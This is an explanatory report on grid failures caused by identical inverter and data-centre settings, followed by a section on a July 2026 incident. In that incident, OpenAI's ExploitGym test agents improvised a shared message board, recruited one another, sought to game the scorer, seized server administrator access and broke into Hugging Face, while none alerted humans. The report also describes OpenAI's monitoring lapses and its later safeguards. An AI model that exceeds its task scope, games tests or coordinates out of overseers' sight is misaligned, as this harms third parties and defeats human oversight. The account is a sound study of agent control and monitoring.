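| Seconds, if the fall continues | Load-shedding relays | Disconnect customers at preset frequencies |
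| Minutes | Central control software, then operators | Adjust power stations, switch lines, ask neighbouring grids for help |

The resistance of spinning machines to changes in frequency is called inertia. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, measures it by a constant H, the energy stored in a generator divided by its rating. A 500 MW generator with an H of 4 seconds holds 2,000 megawatt-seconds, enough to supply its full output for four seconds. If a grid holds E megawatt-seconds in total and suddenly loses ΔP megawatts of supply, its frequency f starts to fall at a rate of

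ΔP × f / (2 × E)

The Texas grid lost 2,560 MW of generation in June 2022. If its rotating machines held 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, that loss would lower the frequency by 0.38 Hz a second. Relays in Texas begin to disconnect customers at 59.3 Hz, which the grid would reach in 1.8 seconds if nothing responded, or 0.9 seconds with half the stored energy. Both times are too short for an operator to do anything useful, so the loss of inertia shortens the time available to governors and batteries but takes no control away from people.

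A generator's inertia works without settings or measurements of the grid, whereas an inverter's response depends on its software. This can be an advantage, since a battery can raise its output in a fraction of a second, well before a steam turbine can. But the software may contain a badly chosen threshold, which the manufacturer may have installed in thousands of devices.

### How an inverter follows the grid

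Most inverters are grid-following, which means that they track a voltage wave that other machines create. Sensors measure the voltage at the inverter's terminals thousands of times a second. The software estimates how far the wave is through its cycle, as an angle between 0 and 360 degrees, and compares each measurement with the voltage that angle implies. If the wave is ahead of the estimate, the software speeds up its internal clock a little, and if the wave is behind, it slows the clock down. Engineers call this routine a phase-locked loop. The inverter uses the angle to time its electronic switches so that its current rises and falls with the voltage.

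The method works well when the inverter's own current hardly affects the voltage it measures. But on a weak grid, the current has to pass through long lines and transformers, which shifts the voltage wave at the inverter's terminals. If the estimate runs slightly ahead of the true wave, the inverter sends its current slightly early, and this moves the local voltage forward too. The software then compares its estimate with a wave that its own mistake has shifted, so the error looks smaller than it is and the correction is too weak.

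Engineers measure the strength of a grid connection by its short-circuit ratio (SCR), which is the power that would flow into a short circuit at the connection point, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), divided by the plant's rated output. If 1,000 MVA would flow where a 200 MW solar farm connects, the ratio is 5. If a storm then brings down a line and the short-circuit power falls to 500 MVA, the ratio is 2.5. If a second 200 MW farm has opened next door, the two share the 500 MVA and their combined ratio is 1.25. Engineers usually call a connection weak when the ratio is below about 3. Closing a nearby traditional power station also lowers the ratio, because traditional generators can feed several times their rated current into a short circuit, while inverters can supply only slightly more than theirs.

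A simplified calculation shows why the ratio matters. Treat the grid as a steady voltage E, as a share of normal, at the far end of a line without resistance. An inverter at full output sends a current in step with its own voltage. The angle δ between the voltage at the inverter and the voltage at the far end satisfies

sin δ = 1 / (SCR × E)

and the signal that corrects the phase-locked loop has only cos δ times its normal strength.

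| SCR | Angle δ in normal conditions | Strength of the correction | Jump in δ if the grid voltage falls by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.5° | 98% | 5° |
| 2.5 | 23.6° | 92% | 11° |
| 1.25 | 53.1° | 60% | No solution |

In the last case sin δ would have to exceed 1, so there is no angle at which the inverter could keep sending its full current in step with its voltage, and it loses synchronism with the grid. Real inverters change their current during a dip to avoid this, and lines have some resistance, so the figures are only approximate.

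### Inverters that oscillate together

Two solar farms on the same power line can set off a growing voltage oscillation even if each is stable when tested alone. Each farm's current affects the voltage that the other measures. When the first farm changes its current, the second measures a shift and responds, and the first then measures that response. Each farm's software needs a few milliseconds to filter its measurements and act on them. At some frequencies, this delay makes the response push the voltage in the direction it is already swinging, which creates a feedback loop with a growth factor above one. At 18 swings a second, with each swing 10% larger than the last, the oscillation doubles in 0.4 seconds.

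West Murray, a sparsely populated area on both sides of the border between Victoria and New South Wales in Australia, has many solar farms and few power stations. In 2019 the national grid operator found that the loss of certain lines could make the inverters of five solar farms there, with a combined capacity of over 300 MW, oscillate against the grid several times a second. The operator limited the farms to half their output from September 2019 until the following April, when new inverter settings solved the problem. Later in 2020, instruments in the same area recorded separate oscillations at 15 to 20 Hz.

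Before dawn on 21 November 2021, an oil-fired power station supplying about 60% of the electricity on the Hawaiian island of Kauai failed. Batteries made up the shortfall quickly enough to prevent a blackout, but the voltage and power then swung at 18 to 20 Hz for about a minute. Researchers traced the swings to the controls of inverter plants, the same fast software that had kept the power on.

### Faults that lasted a twentieth of a second

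In each of the largest sudden losses of solar power in the United States, a short circuit disturbed the voltage for a few cycles, and many plants reacted to it separately. Unlike oscillations, these losses did not depend on inverters affecting one another, as far as the investigations show.

The Blue Cut Fire broke out in southern California on 16 August 2016. Troutman Energy Report's *NERC recommends inverter changes* (2017) says it burned near a corridor with five major transmission lines. The fire caused short circuits, and relays cleared them normally, within about 50 milliseconds, but about 1,200 MW of solar power stopped flowing. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability rules, lists 26 large solar developments with inverters from 10 manufacturers in its *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018).

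Many of the inverters stopped because their controls responded to erroneous, nearly instantaneous measurements of the grid's frequency, according to *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* from ESIG, an association of grid engineers. Others stopped by design, because the voltage had moved more than 10% from normal. A short circuit can cause such a misreading of frequency, which is the rate at which the angle of the wave advances. If the short circuit knocks the wave back by 20 degrees, software that measures over a single cycle finds that the angle has advanced by 340 degrees instead of 360 and computes a frequency of 56.7 Hz. That is low enough to justify an emergency shutdown, even though every generator on the grid is still running at almost exactly 60 Hz.

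The Washington Examiner's *Grid watchdog raises alarm over solar panel problems* reported that the manufacturers concerned recommended changes. The main change, which fixed the problem, was to slow the inverters' response with a delay, so that an inverter waits to see whether a strange reading persists.

Texas had its first large event of this kind on 9 May 2021. A short circuit near Odessa cut solar output by over 1,100 MW at plants up to 200 miles away, according to NERC (2021). TRC's *NERC Issues Odessa Texas Disturbance Report* attributes the largest part, 389 MW, to two plants whose phase-locked loops lost track of the wave, both using inverters from the same manufacturer. *Large Angle Deviation in Grid-Following IBRs Upon Grid Voltage Dip* reports that plants shut down when they detected an angle deviation of about 10 degrees, after the transmission voltage dipped by roughly 30%. The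 simplified formula gives a jump of 11 degrees for such a dip at a short-circuit ratio (SCR) of 2.5. The deviation may therefore have been a real change in the wave, in which case the mistake was to disconnect because of it.

The manufacturer decided that its other protections made this one redundant and now disables it by default. ERCOT confirmed the change at all the manufacturer's large plants in its area, according to NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar*. NERC had advised years earlier that changes in phase should not shut inverters down.

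On 4 June 2022 a short circuit near Odessa, again cleared within 50 milliseconds, caused a loss more than twice as large. ERCOT (2022) counted 542 MW of conventional generation that the fault disconnected directly, 309 MW at a gas plant in south Texas, and 1,709 MW at 14 solar sites. Customers with contracts to switch off in an emergency automatically cut about 1,100 MW of demand. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources* (2022) noted that the total loss of generation was close to the largest sudden loss that Texas plans for.

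The leading causes were different this time. A surge of current shut down inverters at several plants. Three more plants lost a combined 385 MW because a separate function shut down every inverter when the angle moved more than 15 degrees from its expected value. The operators of two of those three told ERCOT that their protection had worked as designed. The repair after 2021 had removed one function from one manufacturer's equipment, but a similar function under another name remained in service. ERCOT found that one plant was back at full output within a minute, while another stayed off until the next day.

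These losses were large in large part because many plants used similar equipment. Inverters from a single manufacturer accounted for 62% of the analysed loss of solar output in 2021 and 65% in 2022. That manufacturer may have supplied more of the plants near Odessa, so its inverters were not necessarily worse. Even so, the figures show that one shared setting can remove a power station's worth of output across a wide area at the same instant.

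In April 2023 a fault in Utah led to the loss of another 921 MW of solar output. NERC found that the protection and controls within each plant had responded unreliably, according to the American Public Power Association. Solar plants had supplied only 26% of the region's generation before the fault, so the grid was not running mostly on inverters.

### Data centres that count to three

Demand can drop as suddenly as supply. On 10 July 2024 a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, home to the world's largest concentration of data centres. Automatic switches repeatedly tried to restore the line. According to NERC's January 2025 incident review, this caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand then disconnected from the grid.

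The data centres disconnected because of how their backup systems counted disturbances. These systems normally switch to batteries during a short dip and return to the grid straight afterwards. But many were set to switch to their own generators after three disturbances within a minute, and to stay there until somebody switched them back by hand. This was a sensible precaution for one building, but it was hazardous when dozens of data centres followed the same rule and experienced the same dips. The grid suddenly had too much supply, and its frequency and voltage rose. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it, and the data centres reconnected over several hours.

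Although 82 seconds is much longer than a cycle of the wave, people could hardly have used the time, because grid operators didn't know the counting rules and no data-centre manager could see how many other centres had reached three. Most of the remedy is work done in advance. Owners can lengthen or vary the count, and grid operators can ask for the settings, include them in their simulations and arrange for demand to return in stages. ERCOT has proposed requiring large electronic loads to stay connected through short dips.

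### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

In the most serious case, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power shortly after 12:33 on 28 April 2025, 27 seconds after the first major disconnection. Digital Substation reports losses of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first in which excessively high voltage caused the cascade.

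Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines supply it when they carry little power. Shunt reactors, which are large coils, absorb it, and power stations can do either.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power and voltage in Spain and Portugal swing 0.63 times a second |
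| 12:19 to 12:22 | Large areas of the European grid swing against one another, about once every five seconds |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, small wind and solar plants lose another 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer near Granada, and 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
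| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open, a second after the link to Morocco |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, still exporting power, disconnects |

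The oscillations were slow enough for people to act on. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports, reconnected lines inside Spain and changed how the direct-current link to France operated. These measures damped the oscillations but also left the lines more lightly loaded, so voltage rose. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that operators had disconnected some shunt reactors during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and needed time to reconnect them. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

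Renewable plants then made the voltage rise worse without malfunctioning. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. If plants absorb 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW they produce, a 500 MW drop in output removes 100 units of absorption, which raises the voltage when it is already too high. A plant that disconnects stops absorbing entirely, so disconnections raised the voltage for the remaining plants and caused more of them to disconnect.

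Conventional power stations should have held the voltage down, but several large ones absorbed the required amount of reactive power less than 75% of the time. The safety margin was also thin, because Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its highest-voltage lines and some plants were entitled to disconnect at that level. The rest of Europe keeps such lines below 420 kilovolts. Other plants disconnected earlier than they should have. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the voltage on the 400-kilovolt side of the Granada transformer was only 417.9 kilovolts when it disconnected, but the voltage on its lower-voltage side had already reached the protection limit. Thousands of rooftop solar systems probably shut down as well, and neither the national nor the local operators could monitor them.

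After Granada, operators had about 19 seconds until the plants near Badajoz disconnected. The next 1,655 MW disconnected in about a second and a half. At a hundredth of that speed, the whole sequence up to 12:33:18 would have taken 35 minutes, and operators could have reconnected the idle reactors, as they had done with others that morning. The cascade was too fast for operators to stop, but its speed did not cause the loop. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade even at full speed.

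The automatic defences worked as designed but still failed, because their designers had planned for falling frequency. Load shedding disconnects customers to balance supply and demand, but it also reduces the load on lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. Bialek (2026), in a seminar at Cambridge, listed this among the steps that pushed voltage up further. The criteria for classifying incidents are also suited to slower events, since high voltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds. In Spain, voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to the chapter of the final report reprinted by gruizlegal (2026) in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*.

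### Who was to blame

Many commentators blamed a lack of inertia, because solar and wind plants were supplying much of Spain's power that day. The panel tested this explanation. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes its conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with significantly higher inertia. The panel wrote that the key phenomenon was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system". ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, also said the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026)).

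That answer is right about inertia, but it somewhat understates the problem with how Spain ran its renewable plants. Their fixed-proportion operation was part of the feedback loop. The plants could have controlled voltage with suitable equipment and settings, but the rules didn't require them to.

The disagreement is mostly about which companies should have prevented the blackout. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that the Spanish government's inquiry of June 2025 blamed errors at conventional power plants and bad planning by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) puts more weight on how the grid was run. The number of power stations scheduled to control voltage was the lowest recorded in 2025, and operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that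 morning. The review argues that this much switching can happen faster than software can check whether each step is safe. EPRI is an American research institute with a good technical reputation, but the electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and both own plants whose conduct was in question.

In April 2026 Spain's market regulator, the CNMC, opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a possible "very serious" infringement in how it had scheduled power stations, and 19 cases over plants owned by Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy and others (Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026)). The CNMC stressed that these cases don't assign the cause of the blackout to anyone. In a Senate inquiry the same week, the conservative opposition held the energy minister and the head of Red Eléctrica directly responsible, while the governing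 Socialists called the blackout "multifactorial" (Libertad Digital's *Lluvia de expedientes de la CNMC por el apagón* (2026)).

By December 2026 the regulator had calculated its first proposed fines, which are for minor breaches and capped at €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, are among those facing the few "very serious" cases (El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026)). The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)). Legal responsibility will therefore remain unsettled long after engineers have agreed on how the blackout happened.

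### Ride-through, grid-forming inverters and simulation

Ride-through rules require a plant to stay connected through a disturbance of a given depth and length. American federal regulators approved such a standard for inverter plants in July 2025, to be phased in from 2026. The European panel wants similar protection against high voltage for small solar systems, along with checks on the settings of plants already in service. Some shutdowns are still necessary, because an inverter's semiconductors can burn out within microseconds if the current is too high. Old equipment is the larger problem. After the 2021 event in Texas, NERC warned that the function at fault might still be active in other inverters, and that their owners would have to ask for it to be changed.

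To control voltage, the panel recommends that renewable plants adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage they measure, and that software switch shunt reactors automatically. It also advises operators to keep enough fast-acting reactive power in reserve for sudden voltage changes, according to Enlit. This advice is sound for Spain, where manual switching was too slow. But following it would add more fast controllers that measure and act on the same voltage, which is how the oscillations in West Murray arose. The recommendations are voluntary, and Spain would have to coordinate the controllers' settings as carefully as it buys the equipment.

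A grid-following inverter measures the grid's voltage and calculates what current to send. A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave, and its current depends on the difference between that wave and the grid's. When the grid's voltage jumps, the inverter's current changes at once, much as a spinning generator's would, without waiting for software to estimate the voltage's phase angle. But the inverter can't supply much more than its rated current, so in a severe fault it reaches a limit that a generator would not.

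The evidence for grid-forming inverters is promising. In tests that connected real inverters to a simulated small grid, the grid was stable without any grid-forming inverters as long as the average inertia constant was above 0.6 seconds. Between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, it needed grid-forming capacity equal to 12% of the generation online, and with even less inertia it needed 27 to 29%. The share of power that came from inverters did not predict whether the grid was stable. Outside the laboratory, Kauai's utility changed some battery plants to grid-forming control, and a generator failure in 2023 reportedly did not lead to the oscillation that followed a similar failure in 2021. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two events on one island and other conditions will have differed.

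Simulating a plant before it connects could catch many of these faults. Conventional grid studies treat voltage as a smooth wave whose size and angle change slowly, so they can't show an inverter misreading a single cycle. Electromagnetic transient studies calculate the wave itself in steps of microseconds, ideally with the manufacturer's own control code. Australia requires such models from new plants. The models are slow to run, and they are accurate only if they match the installed equipment. NERC noted after the second Odessa event that changes to one manufacturer's controls would require a new model. A software update can therefore leave an approved plant running controls that nobody has tested.

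### Ordinary instability and identical settings

None of this supports the claim that machine systems start behaving differently once they act faster than people can react. People were never part of a grid's subsecond response, so they can't drop out of it as Johnson and colleagues suppose they do in markets. Blackout statistics don't support the claim either. Large blackouts in North America already followed something close to a power law in the 1980s and 1990s, when grids had hardly any inverters, and there have been far too few inverter events since 2016 to fit a distribution.

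The grid failures are also much better understood than the price jumps. Engineers can model two inverters on a weak line, predict the frequency at which they will oscillate, and stop the oscillation by changing a setting. The panel could simulate the Iberian cascade with more reactive power and see it stop. Nobody can do this for the fall in Ambac's share price, because the programs involved are unknown. Control instability explains the West Murray oscillations and a voltage feedback loop explains the Iberian cascade, so neither explanation requires a new kind of phase.

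Like the crowds in Johnson and Zhao's market model, the Odessa plants and the Virginia data centres acted together because they had the same settings and received the same signal, though they weren't competing for anything.

Germany fixed this problem before it caused a blackout. Its rules had required solar inverters to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. By about 2011 there were so many inverters that a small rise in frequency could have disconnected several times as much generation as the 3,000 MW of reserve power that continental Europe keeps ready. From 2012 the government made the owners of roughly 300,000 installations modify their inverters. Some now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, and others disconnect at different frequencies over a wider range, so they still act in a fraction of a second but no longer all disconnect at once.

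## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could attack software. It had meant to keep each agent isolated, but more than a thousand of them, nearly all running the same model, acted together by writing to one another, whereas identical inverters can act together just by responding to the same voltage. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

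Most of what is known about the attack comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two staff from METR, which measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

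### From a stuck agent to 1,200

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow the attack. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

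From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. They all fetched software packages from the same internal server, and some discovered they could leave notes there. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Others found it, answered, and turned the server into a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it.

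| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents are using the server as a message board. They let the run continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing on 7 July. |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
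| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
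| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |

The attack had largely died down before anybody tried to stop it. All eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators had stopped running by early 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many stopped together, but thinks an outside process probably killed them.

### Ten messages a minute

METR's categories add up to 70,288 messages and 5,161 files between 7 and 13 July, or about 75,000 items. Nearly all of them fall in the 121 hours after the first post on the main board, so the group averaged about ten a minute. The average per agent was 63 items, which would be one every two hours if every agent had been there throughout, but most were there for much less time. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, nearly seven a minute as a group and about one every eight minutes each.

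The agents also took minutes or hours to respond to one another, so a person could have kept up with any single conversation. One agent created a mailbox for replies, and another copied the idea seven minutes later. An earlier mailbox went about five hours without a message from the agent it was meant for. When an agent announced a risky step and gave the others roughly 40 seconds to object, none of them answered in time.

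Keeping up with the whole group would have taken ten people reading at all times, if each message took a minute. At ten seconds a message, two people at a time could have skimmed the board day and night, but the messages were strings of abbreviations that METR found hard to understand without their context. The readers would also have needed software to find the messages, because the agents cut files into pieces and the server's raw list grew by about 2.6 entries a second.

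METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, which was more text than its investigators could read. Many transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one million tokens each, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 working years. METR therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The copies wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

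### How the agents recruited one another

At first only about a fifth of the agents on the board were working against Hugging Face. After one of them obtained internal data on 11 July, participation climbed steeply from about 06:00, and by 16:00 most messages concerned the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. Each success drew in more agents, which made further successes more likely, but this feedback loop took most of a day to build.

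Some agents directed others. One took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. It also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the other agents information. One recruiter told a hesitant agent that its sacrifice would save hundreds.

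In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. One justified continuing by writing "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back. When one agent asked on the board whether it might e-mail the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But posts on the board usually encouraged agents to go further. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

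METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) reports in Redwood's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They didn't rely on it because they assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Most of their work over the following days, including the attack, was an attempt to get around this nonexistent check.

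OpenAI's report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to copy. The two motives are hard to separate. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR's analysis found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. It classed the scorer as the primary motive for about 60, but the investigators had no time to check this carefully. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

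### Two weeks of warning

OpenAI's security software, which watched for unusual network and account activity, raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. An internal team had noticed agents using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. Staff who investigated the June alert knew about the board two weeks before the attack and decided to let the run continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the board's significance.

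Neither report records an alert reaching OpenAI's responders from 8 to 19 July, the most important period. OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning mainly when staff used them for programming, and much less in research runs. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first obtained its data. OpenAI took more than eight days to begin stopping its runs. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) highlights that OpenAI learned what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

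The agents' speed therefore explains little of the delay. If they had been a hundred times slower, the eleven and a half hours between the first data theft and the first command on Hugging Face's servers would have lasted 48 days, and Hugging Face would surely have acted sooner. But the staff who let the June run continue had enough time, and slower agents would not have changed their minds. The number of agents mattered more, since nobody could have read all the messages from tens of thousands of them. But a few dozen messages would have been enough to show what was going on, and staff had already seen such messages in an earlier run, so the number of agents doesn't explain the failure either.

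Response speed mattered most on 19 July, when OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents from the tests still running gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Halting the runs within minutes would have prevented much of this.

### Thirty minutes to notice, thirty to decide

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers. It has since restricted network access for research agents, put risky agents in stronger isolation and begun extending automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing.

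Under its new monitoring, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. At July's average rate, the agents would exchange about 600 messages and files in the hour these two limits allow. The attack took much longer than an hour to develop, so the limits are probably short enough to deal with a repeat of it, but not with an attack by a faster group.

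The second limit is more valuable because staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI tuned its searches with hindsight, and METR did not see the report before publication or examine the new safeguards. An earlier page also would not have helped if the people who received it had made the same decision as in June.

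OpenAI also set the limits of METR's inquiry. It chose the dates and approved seven questions, none of which covered how well its safeguards or its own response had worked, and it could remove unpublished information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the narrow period. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as plane crash investigators. METR took no fee, and it praised OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Still, OpenAI's account is the only source for the important decisions of 27 June and 5 July. In August the company was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

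### A machine ecology or a badly run test

The case for blaming the test is strong. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, trained them to persist, switched off safeguards and let them share a server even though it had already found them misusing it. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents with the instructions and software that customers get were more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance. None of these explanations relies on a theory of machine populations.

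The test was only part of the reason 700 agents attacked the same company. Agents also joined because others had. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, because some experiments required one agent to fail so that others could learn from it. The word "ecology" was meant to describe this kind of behaviour.

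Unlike participants in a market, the board's users mostly cooperated and were nearly identical. METR saw no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work, and their similarity may be why they understood one another's cryptic notes so quickly. If 95% of a population runs one model, nearly all of it can share the same bad inclination, much as one manufacturer's setting disconnected many Texan solar plants at once.

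The agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the message board, so a single agent would have misbehaved too, though probably with less success. OpenAI traces the habit of leaving notes for other agents to training, where serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one run. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions, had failed as much as security had. METR adds that agents from other companies have improvised message boards in other incidents, so a fault in one company's test cannot fully explain the behaviour.

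OpenAI's choices probably made the attack possible, and the interaction between agents probably made it large. Researchers could measure the effect of interaction by giving the same impossible tasks to two groups of agents in a sealed copy of the environment, one with a shared board and one without, and counting how many in each group tried to break out.

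## Whether language-model agents will interact at machine speed

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took minutes or hours to answer one another. Language models can answer much faster, and chip designers are trying to speed them up further. How close agents come to the speed of trading programs will depend partly on hardware and partly on whether anyone profits from quicker replies.

### How long a reply takes

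Most current models can reason before they answer by writing out intermediate steps. Customers choose how much reasoning to pay for, which largely determines how long they wait. In November 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of measurements from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, listed the delay before OpenAI's model begins its answer as 3.07 seconds at the lowest setting and 200.35 seconds at the highest. The median for models in a similar price range was 12.58 seconds. GPT-6 Astra then writes about 50 tokens a second (Artificial Analysis recorded 54 in September).

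The table assumes replies of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. In an exchange, one agent replies and then the other does.

| Reasoning setting | Delay before the answer | Complete reply | One exchange | Score on the company's intelligence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 s | 7 s | 14 s | 43 |
| Medium | 5.9 s | 10 s | 20 s | 52 |
| High | 36.7 s | 41 s | 81 s | 55 |
| Extra high | 96.5 s | 101 s | 3 min 21 s | 55 |
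| Maximum | 200.4 s | 204 s | 6 min 49 s | 57 |

Even at the lowest setting, a reply takes 13 times as long as an ordinary adult needs to choose between two buttons. Trading is much faster. The typical race on the London Stock Exchange was decided by 46 microseconds, about 1/150,000 of the time a seven-second reply takes.

Supervising a conversation, however, takes longer than pressing a button, because the supervisor has to read it. At 250 words a minute, a 150-word message takes 36 seconds to read. Two agents at the low or medium setting would send between three and five more messages in that time. At the high setting, where each reply takes 41 seconds, a reader could just keep up. Conversations between agents can therefore already be too fast for anyone who must understand a message before acting on it, even though each round takes many seconds.

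### A step that uses a tool

Agents also have to wait for results when they search the web, run programs or edit files. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) records about 357,000 steps from 43 developers' everyday use of the programming agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. In each step the model reads the history, writes something and usually calls a tool.

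| Part of a step | Median | Mean | One in ten takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model responds | 4.9 s | 11.5 s | 20.2 s |
| The tool runs | 0.1 s | 16.8 s | 10.0 s |

The average step takes about 28 seconds, so an exchange in which two agents each take one such step lasts nearly a minute. A typical step is much quicker because most tools finish almost at once. Tool calls longer than a minute make up 4% of calls but 85% of the time spent running tools.

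These figures come from programmers' own work, and other tasks use slower tools. *SPORK* (2026) found a median tool time of 1.19 seconds on a benchmark in which agents search for and read web pages, and one call in twenty took more than 70 seconds. An agent that has to look something up before it replies will often keep the other agent waiting, however fast its model is.

### Faster chips and decoding

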